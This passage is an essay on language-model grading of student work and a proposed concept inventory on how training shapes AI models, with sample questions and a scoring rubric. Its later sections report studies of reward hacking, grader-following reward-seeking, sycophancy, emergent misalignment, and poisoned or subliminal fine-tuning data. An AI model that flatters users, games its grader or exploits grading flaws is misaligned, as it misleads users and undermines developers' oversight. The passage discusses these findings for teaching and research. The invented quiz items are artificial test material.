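Details about the student can also influence a language model's marks. Hardy gave ChatGPT the same third-grade essay twice, changing only the student's race in the prompt. ChatGPT gave the essay 1 out of 2 when the student was described as White and 0 when the student was described as Black. A language model can give the same text different marks by chance, so a single pair of scores does not show how large or common the bias is. Leaving personal details out of the prompt is an easy precaution, though a student's dialect may still hint at them.

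EvoGrader always gives the same answer the same marks unless someone retrains it. A language model may not, although *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts* found large models highly consistent when they scored doctors' short case summaries more than once, especially with good prompts. Companies also replace their models every few months, which matters more for measuring learning. Suppose 30 of 100 students hold a misconception both before and after a course. If the old version scores the first set of answers, finds all 30 and wrongly detects the misconception in 10% of the others, it reports 37. If the new version scores the second set and also finds all 30, but is wrong about only 2% of the others, it reports about 31, and the class appears to have improved although the number of students with the misconception hasn't changed. A teacher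 can avoid this by keeping the answers from before the course and scoring both sets with the same version.

Schools also have to consider the privacy of students' writing. EvoGrader does not keep uploaded files. Pan and Nehm write that answers sent to commercial language models became the companies' property, but the OpenAI policy they quote describes only collecting the text and using it to improve services. Even that may be more than students have agreed to. A school can keep answers private by running an open model on its own computers, as Pan and Nehm did with two smaller models. Those models performed poorly with a basic prompt, but the success of fine-tuned open models in the German competition suggests that a school can do this without losing accuracy.

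EvoGrader is free to use because other people had already spent 685 hours scoring answers. Fine-tuning BERT took answers from 669 students, and scoring that many by hand takes about 45 hours per question at four minutes each. Prompting a language model requires far less preparation but costs money every time. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues paid about $1,000 to have GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 each score 304 answers. At that rate, using one model to score two answers from each of 300 students would cost roughly $1,000, or about $25 for each of the 40 hours of hand scoring saved. The researchers sent a separate request for every idea and repeated it three times, so a simpler procedure would be much cheaper, though possibly less accurate.

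Gurin Schleifer and colleagues suggest having the program score the answers that look fully right or fully wrong and a person score those in between. This would save time where the models are most reliable, but a middling answer that the program mistook for an excellent one would never reach the person. The teacher would also need to check a random sample of the answers scored only by the program.

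## What an inventory on how training shapes AI models would need to test

Training and natural selection both work through a long series of small changes, and both can produce results that look designed. People also make similar mistakes when they explain the results, such as saying that a chatbot is polite because a programmer wrote a rule about politeness. Researchers have built several good tests of general AI knowledge, but nobody seems to have published an inventory on how training shapes a model's behaviour.

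### What existing tests ask about training

Many questionnaires on AI literacy ask people to rate their own knowledge, which is a poor substitute for testing it. Markus, Carolus and Wienrich (2025), in *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy*, gathered 282 questions from earlier tests and online courses, cut them to 107 and gave those to 514 adults in Germany. They kept 51 for the final test, AICOS. Scores correlated at only 0.04 with people's ratings of their own AI literacy, but at 0.58 with a set of questions from two earlier tests. Reliability was 0.83, but it might be lower in a new group, because this figure comes from the same people whose answers helped to select the questions.

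In *GLAT*, Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2024) wrote 25 questions on generative AI and kept 20. The test's reliability was 0.80 with 355 students. In a separate group of 83, students who scored higher did better on tasks with a chatbot, but students' ratings of their own ChatGPT skills did not predict success.

The GLAT tests whether students know how a language model generates text (by predicting the next word) and why its knowledge may be out of date. It has no questions on how training changes a model. The only question on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, was about why it matters. Jin and colleagues dropped this question because it did not separate strong students from weak ones well enough. Two of its options were defensible: that alignment makes systems safer and truer to human values, and that it brings responses closer to users' requests. The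 word "reward" appears only in a wrong answer that describes a token as a reward for users who contribute data.

*From School AI Readiness to Student AI Literacy* (2026) reports that more than 1.8 million vocational students took a ten-question adaptation of the GLAT. The adaptation had a reliability of 0.63, and only 8.2% of students answered the hardest question correctly.

In *Development and validation of a short AI literacy test (AILIT-S)*, Hornberger, Bewersdorff and colleagues used answers from 1,465 university students in Germany, Britain and the United States to shorten a 28-question test to ten questions. Reliability fell from 0.74 to 0.61, and they advise using the short form only to compare groups. Scores on the two forms correlated at 0.91, but partly because the ten questions are also among the 28.

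Two other tests are called concept inventories. *Developing and Validating the Artificial Intelligence Literacy Concept Inventory* (Zhang, Perry and Lee, 2024) presents 20 questions for middle school, validated with 981 students. *Towards Validating an Artificial Intelligence Concept Inventory for Non-Experts (AICI-NE)* (Mannila, Henry and colleagues, 2026) offers a first draft for the general public, with distractors based on mistakes people have made. *Assessing Machine Learning understanding in High School Healthcare AI curriculum* (Cassidy, Karch and colleagues) describes a further test, which accompanies a course on AI in medicine.

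The German-language Concept Inventory on Machine Learning (CIML) is the closest to an inventory on training. Marx, Leonhardt and Bergner used it in *Impact of a Data-driven Teaching Approach on 9th Graders Conceptual Understanding*. The inventory has seven questions about face recognition on a phone and the same seven about ChatGPT. The distractors come from documented misconceptions, such as the beliefs that developers program everything a model does, that a model stores its training data and looks things up in it, or that it keeps learning from its users.

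| Test | Questions | What it covers about training | Is reward a listed topic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-CI (middle school) | 20 | General ideas of machine learning; learning from labelled examples | No |
| GLAT | 20 | Next-word prediction; out-of-date knowledge; bias from past data | No |
| AICOS | 51 | Basic functions of AI, among six broad areas | No |
| AILIT, long form | 28 | Optimization; training and test data; human influence; learning from user data | No |
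| CIML | 14 | How a model arises from data; what developers program; training as against use | No |

Marx and colleagues gave the CIML to 83 ninth-graders before and after a three-hour workshop in which students trained an image classifier. The average score rose from 26.4 to 31.0 out of 51. On most questions, students mark each of several statements true or false, so random guessing would give an average of about 25. The first average may have been close to that because the students knew little, or because their correct ideas and misconceptions cancelled out.

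After the workshop, fewer students believed that models keep learning during use, but the belief in stored data persisted. Fewer also recognised that ChatGPT generates text using rules it has learned itself. Marx and colleagues suspect that the workshop's emphasis on developers' decisions made the system seem less autonomous. An inventory therefore has to test whether students understand both what developers decide and what they leave to training.

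### Parameters, loss, gradients and reward

A language model is a formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Given some text, it calculates a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In pretraining, developers have the model predict each next token in an enormous collection of text and adjust its parameters as it goes.

The loss measures how bad a prediction was. If the model gave a probability of 20% to the token that actually came next, the loss is −ln(0.20), or about 1.61. At 25% it would be 1.39. The gradient records how quickly the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly. An update then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that should lower the loss:

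new value = old value − step size × gradient

A parameter of 0.50 with a gradient of 2 and a step size of 0.01 becomes 0.48. The computer repeats this for all the parameters and then moves on to more text.

Developers usually go on to fine-tune the model on a smaller set of examples or tasks. In one form of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and a person or a program scores each one with a number called the reward. Training then updates the model so that answers that earned more reward become more likely. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) describes a simple reward program that extracts the model's final answer and compares it with the correct one.

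Suppose that a model faced with a hard question either guesses or admits that it does not know, and that only the admission earns a reward of 1. Let *p* be the chance of an admission, and let a single parameter set its log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The average update is then

rise in log-odds = step size × *p* × (1 − *p*)

In the butterfly example, the odds of being dark doubled every generation, however rare the dark butterflies were. In this kind of training, a rare answer gains more slowly, because the model seldom produces it and so is seldom rewarded for it. With a step size of 1, an update raises a 10% chance of admitting ignorance to about 10.8%, but a 0.1% chance only to about 0.1001%. If the model never admits ignorance, it never earns the reward, and the updates have no effect.

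### Why the evolution questions cannot be translated

One distractor in the finch question from the shortened CINS is that each finch's traits change. That option would be roughly right if the question were about a language model, because gradient training changes a single model step by step and doesn't need a population.

| Statement | Natural selection | Gradient training |
|---|---|---|
| The individual gradually changes | Wrong | Roughly right: each update changes the same model |
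| Changes acquired along the way pass on | Wrong for changes to the body | Right if developers continue from the saved parameters |
| New variation arises without regard to whether it helps | Right | Wrong for updates, which follow the gradient; closer for outputs, which vary partly by chance |
| The trait exists because someone intended it | Wrong | Sometimes right, but training can also produce traits that nobody intended |

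Small changes to a model's parameters can sometimes produce a sudden change in what it does. Developers may also train several versions of a model and keep the best, which is selection among models. An inventory question must therefore describe the training procedure clearly enough to rule out other processes.

Students who have just learned about evolution may apply its ideas to AI training and imagine many fixed models competing until one type takes over. This misconception would make a good distractor, but it could not be taken from a test of evolution.

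### The content and the experiments behind the answer keys

Biologists have had more than a century to agree on how selection works. Research on AI training is much younger, so each answer key should be based on a repeatable experiment as well as expert opinion.

The inventory would need to test whether people understand that training changes parameters the model uses for many tasks. Fine-tuning alters the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) lists as a misconception the idea that it adds a removable safety filter to a neutral core. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports that models fine-tuned to write code with security flaws without telling the user then gave harmful answers to some questions unrelated to code. This result is hard to explain if fine-tuning only added a separate rule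 about code.

Experts disagree about how deeply fine-tuning usually changes a model. *LIMA* (Zhou et al., 2023) argued that models acquire almost all their knowledge in pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly teaches a style of answering. Other researchers have undone much of a model's safety training with a little more fine-tuning. A fair distractor would be that fine-tuning leaves the parameters unchanged, which is false on either view. The claim that its effects are easy to reverse should not be a distractor, because it is sometimes true.

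**Pretraining and sampling.** Reward can only strengthen behavior that a model already produces at least occasionally. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* tested this on a puzzle about finding paths through a network. When the starting model never found a correct path, several methods meant to help it learn failed, but adding easier puzzles to the training eventually enabled it to solve the hard ones. The starting model also affects how a model works through problems after training. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) cites an experiment by Gandhi and colleagues in which different pretrained models went through reinforcement learning and ended up differing in how much they checked their work and backtracked from mistakes.

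**Different ways to generalize.** A model can behave perfectly in training for more than one reason, and those reasons may lead to different behaviour later. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic demonstration, which uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps towards a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end. It missed the coin much less often when even a small share of the training levels had the coin in a random place.

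The same thing happens in language models. When Betley and colleagues changed the users' requests so that the insecure code was for a computer security class, the harmful answers to unrelated questions did not appear. The code was equally flawed in both versions, but a different kind of assistant would write it in each case, and this apparently affected what the model learned.

Reading the training examples is not always enough to predict their effect. In *Subliminal Learning*, a 2025 study by Cloud, Le and colleagues, a model that tended to name owls as its favourite animal generated lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also came to favour owls, but only if the two had started from the same model or closely matched ones. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues reported in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that data can pass a safety screen and still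 make a model misbehave broadly. A month later, Clarke and colleagues showed in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* that adding harmless data can sometimes strengthen the effect of harmful data.

These results contradict the natural assumption that clean data simply dilute bad data. Content still matters, since most training on polite answers makes a model more polite. The answer key should therefore include only the claim that an example's effect depends on its content, the starting model and the other data.

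**Learning in weights and within a conversation.** *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) showed that GPT-3 could pick up many tasks from a few examples in its input, without any change to its weights. Lin distinguishes this kind of memory, which is held in the input, from what the weights contain and from notes or files that a product stores separately. A chatbot that remembers a user's name a week later may be using stored notes, while its weights stay the same.

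Developers choose the starting model, the data, the reward and when to stop training, but they do not set the parameters one by one. Training can also increase the reward without producing the behavior they wanted. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* notes earlier research which found that scores from an automatic judge can keep rising during training while the real quality of the answers stalls or falls.

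### Whether a trained model may come to pursue reward

"The chatbot flatters users to get reward" is ambiguous in much the same way as "polar bears have thick fur to keep warm". It may mean that flattery earned reward in training, so updates made it more common. Or it may mean that the chatbot has some representation of reward and flatters users as a way to get it. A goal never explains how polar bears came to have thick fur, but it might explain the behavior of a model that can plan, and experts disagree about how likely that is.

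In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, AI researcher Alex Turner argued that reward is best understood as part of the calculation that changes a model's parameters. The model need not receive the reward as input or represent it at all. Training strengthens whatever led to the rewarded behaviour, which may be a habit such as going right in CoinRun. Turner accepted that a model could come to value reward to some degree but thought reward was unlikely to become its main motive. Human evolution is a rough parallel, since it favoured ancestors who left more offspring, yet few people try to have as many children as possible.

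Other researchers think that capable models may well come to pursue reward, or the approval of the person or system grading them. Language models are trained on text that describes how developers train them, and they can often work out how a task will be graded. A model that aims for a high grade can do well on thousands of tasks, including those where the grader rewards something the developer did not want. Training on so many tasks might favour this one strategy over a separate habit for each.

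A model that aims for a good grade is hard to tell apart from one that aims to do the task, because both act alike whenever the grader rewards the right behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports a way to distinguish them. The researchers fine-tuned models on invented documents to change their beliefs about what the grader rewards, so that the grader's preferences conflicted with those of users or developers. They then measured whose preferences the models followed.

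The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during reinforcement learning for capabilities, without safety training. These versions often sided with the grader, and later versions tended to do so more. They also trained another model, gpt-oss-120b, to exploit flaws in grading. Its average shift in favour of the grader was 86%, compared with 33% for the unmodified model.

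The 86% result shows that the method can detect a model trained to exploit graders, but not how common such models are. The o3 results are more informative because nobody set out to make that model follow the grader. Even so, a model might follow the grader as the best available guide to what the task requires, without valuing the reward itself. The two sides' predictions for real use also depend on safety training, which these versions of o3 had not received.

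The findings count against any claim that reward training never produces reward-seeking, but they do not refute Turner's basic point that reward does not automatically become a model's goal. An inventory can safely mark two statements as wrong: that a model must want reward because developers trained it with reward, and that a model could never come to want reward. Until experts agree on how likely a given model is to want reward, the inventory should not score students on that question. A teacher could still ask students which experiment would change their minds.

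### Three questions

The following questions are invented, and they avoid technical terms so that people can attempt them before a course. *The Benefits and Challenges of a Quantum Computing Concept Inventory* (2025) attributes part of the Force Concept Inventory's success to its everyday scenarios and lack of jargon, and warns that a pretest on an unfamiliar subject can be a very negative experience.

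> **Question 1.** A company trains a language model further on thousands of short replies that its staff wrote to customers. The model used to give long replies. Now its replies are short, even on subjects the staff never wrote about. What best explains the change?
>
> A. The model keeps a copy of the staff's replies and looks up the closest one each time.
>
> B. Training changed many of the numbers the model uses to produce its replies, a little at a time.
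>
> C. The programmers read the staff's replies and wrote a rule that the model's replies must be short.
>
> D. The company started with many models that never changed, and those with short replies gradually replaced the rest.

The answer is B. Option A expresses a belief in stored data and option C a belief in programmed behaviour, both of which Marx and colleagues describe. Option D wrongly applies natural selection to this case. Option A needs careful testing in interviews, because models do memorise some passages and many products search a collection of documents. The spread of short replies to new subjects resembles the broad effects that Betley and colleagues found. A test developer could check the answer key directly by fine-tuning a small open model on short replies.

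> **Question 2.** A computer program controls a robot in a simulated warehouse. During training, it gets a point each time it takes a parcel to the blue shelf. The blue shelf always stands next to the window. After training, someone moves the blue shelf to the opposite wall. What will the robot do with the next parcel?
>
> A. It will go to the blue shelf, because that is what it got points for.
>
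> B. It will go to the window, because a trained program can only repeat movements it has stored.
>
> C. It might go to the shelf or to the window, because both would have earned the same points in training.
>
> D. It will stop, because nobody has written instructions for the new layout.

The CoinRun results support answer C. Students who choose A assume that a program learns exactly what its developers meant to reward. C is also the cautious option, so some students will choose it without understanding why it is right. A partner question should describe the same robot but put the blue shelf in a different place in each training room. "It will probably go to the blue shelf" would then be the best answer, and a student who always prefers the cautious option would miss it.

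> **Question 3.** On Monday, Ana explains the rules of a card game she invented to a chatbot, and by the end of the chat it plays well. On Tuesday, Ben starts a new chat on his own account, and the chatbot does not know the game. The company did not train the chatbot between the two chats, and the chatbot cannot save notes or search the internet. Why could it play on Monday?
>
> A. Ana's explanation changed the chatbot permanently, but the change from one chat was too small for Ben to notice.
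>
> B. The chatbot already knew the game from its training, and Ana's explanation reminded it.
>
> C. The chatbot could use Ana's explanation because it was part of the same chat, but the chatbot itself did not change.
>
> D. The chatbot learned the game permanently but keeps what each person teaches it separate.

The answer is C because GPT-3 could use examples in its input. Option A matches the belief in continuous learning. Option D might attract people who have used a chatbot with a memory feature, so the question rules out saved notes. If interviews show that readers overlook the sentence about saved notes, the developers should move or rewrite it.

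### An open question and its rubric

An open question modelled on ACORNS would ask how AI researchers would explain how a model with a certain habit developed from an earlier version without it, or the reverse. For example:

> People rated answers from an early version of a company's chatbot, and the company used the ratings as a reward in training. The early version rarely agreed with users who were wrong, but the released version often does. The company has not trained it since its release. How would AI researchers explain how this habit developed?

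The scenario is realistic. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, a 2023 paper, Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user to a correct one. The rubric below has six scientific ideas and four possible misconceptions. Unlike the ACORNS rubric, it lets a scorer enter a question mark where the wording is unclear. The marks are for this invented answer:

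> People gave the chatbot better scores when it agreed with them, so it worked out that agreeing gets points. Each time it agreed and scored well, the training changed its numbers so it was a bit more likely to agree again. It also learns from everybody who chats with it now, so it gets worse every day.

| Idea | What a scorer looks for | Mark | Words in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied outputs | The early version already agreed at some times and not at others | ? | "Each time it agreed" |
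| Earlier training | Pretraining or other earlier training made such answers possible | 0 | None |
| Reward | The ratings favoured some answers over others | 1 | "better scores when it agreed" |
| Update | Training changes parameters so that rewarded answers become more likely | 1 | "changed its numbers" |
| Accumulation | Many small changes add up | 1 | "Each time", "a bit more likely" |
| Generalization | The habit spreads to new questions or users | 0 | None |
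| Programmed rule (misconception) | Someone wrote an instruction to agree | 0 | None |
| Stored answers (misconception) | The model looks up old answers | 0 | None |
| Learning during use (misconception) | Every chat changes the model | 1 | "learns from everybody who chats with it now" |
| Reward as the assumed goal (misconception) | The model must want reward because developers used reward to train it | ? | "worked out that agreeing gets points" |

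The phrase "worked out that agreeing gets points" may be shorthand for the process in the next sentence, or the student may believe that the chatbot was trying to get points. Experts disagree about reward-seeking, so neither reading is an error in itself. The scorer would enter a 1 only if the student treated that goal as an automatic result of training with reward. A useful follow-up would be "How could you find out whether the chatbot was trying to get points?"

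The claim that the model learns during use counts as an error here only because, in the question, training has stopped. Some companies train later models on saved conversations, so the same claim could be correct about another product.

### How to validate the test

Validation should begin with expert agreement, although this is easy to overrate. Jin and colleagues consulted experts while writing the GLAT, but their figures for content validity came from 200 students who rated how well the test covered the subject. Students can judge whether a question is clear but are unlikely to know which important ideas are missing.

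For a test on training, about 20 researchers could answer every question independently, without seeing the key. The panel should include people on both sides of the dispute about reward. The developers might keep a question only if at least 18 researchers choose the intended answer, and ask the others why they chose differently. If the panel splits along the lines of the dispute, the developers should use the question for discussion rather than scoring.

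The developers would then draw distractors from beginners' answers, some of which are already available. *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026) analyses 162 pairs of student explanations of why language models sometimes produce wrong or strange text, collected before and after a lesson on training such models. Mentions of misconceptions, such as the idea that the model "searches the web", fell from 37 to 10. The remaining ten may be particularly useful as distractors, since the lesson did not correct them.

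A language model could draft questions faster, but the drafts would still need this work. Küchemann, Rau and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT's quality*, had ChatGPT write 100 physics questions and discarded 70 for faults such as physically wrong statements or more than one correct answer. The best 15 worked almost as well with students as the Force Concept Inventory, but the researchers still concluded that matching distractors closely to students' difficulties requires human oversight or student interviews. They used an early version of ChatGPT, and current models would probably make fewer physics errors, but a model still cannot observe which mistakes a particular group of beginners makes.

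About 30 people should then think aloud as they answer the finished questions, in case some choose C in the robot question only because it sounds cautious.

The examples also need to vary, because surface features may affect answers about AI training as they do on evolution tests. Students in the workshop that Marx and colleagues studied had trained a system to recognise images, yet their answers improved more on text generation than on face recognition. A trial could test each idea in at least three settings, such as a chatbot, a game and an image classifier. It could also pair questions about habits a model gains with questions about habits it loses, since nobody knows whether the loss of a habit is as hard to explain as the loss of a trait in evolution.

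Such a trial would need several hundred people. Markus and colleagues aimed for at least 500 to estimate the properties of each question reliably. Few courses on AI training are that large, so the researchers would probably have to recruit online and test some participants under supervision to check for help from chatbots. About 20 questions should be enough for comparing groups. If they were as consistent with one another as the ten in the short test by Hornberger and colleagues, the test's reliability would be about 0.76 by the standard formula.

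The most demanding test would be to have people predict the results of training runs they have never seen. Evolution researchers can rarely do this because natural selection takes too long in most species, but fine-tuning a small model may take only hours. The inventory's designers could prepare 30 harmless experiments, describe the starting model, the data and the reward for each, and ask participants for the probability of a stated result. For example, participants might estimate how likely it is that training a model on formal letters also makes its jokes more formal.

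A simple way to score a prediction is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the result occurs and 0 if it does not. A prediction of 80% scores 0.04 if the result occurs and 0.64 if it does not. Answering 50% every time gives 0.25, so an average below that shows some skill. The training should have the stated effect in about half of the experiments. Otherwise, someone who had read that narrow training has broad effects could do well by predicting broad effects every time.

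If the inventory measures understanding of training, people with higher scores should make better predictions. If that advantage disappears among people with the same score on a general AI test, the new inventory adds little. The link may be modest. Jin and colleagues found that, after allowing for other abilities, students who scored one standard deviation higher on the GLAT did only about 0.22 standard deviations better on the chatbot tasks. Researchers would need about 400 people to estimate a correlation of 0.2 with reasonable precision, giving a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.10 to 0.29.

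Experts should make the predictions too. Some results on narrow training surprised many researchers, so even a perfect score on the inventory would not guarantee good forecasts. If experts did no better than beginners at predicting a certain kind of experiment, the inventory should not include a question that treats the outcome as predictable. The test would also need new experiments every year or two, because test-takers may already know published results and a pattern found in today's small models may not hold in later ones.
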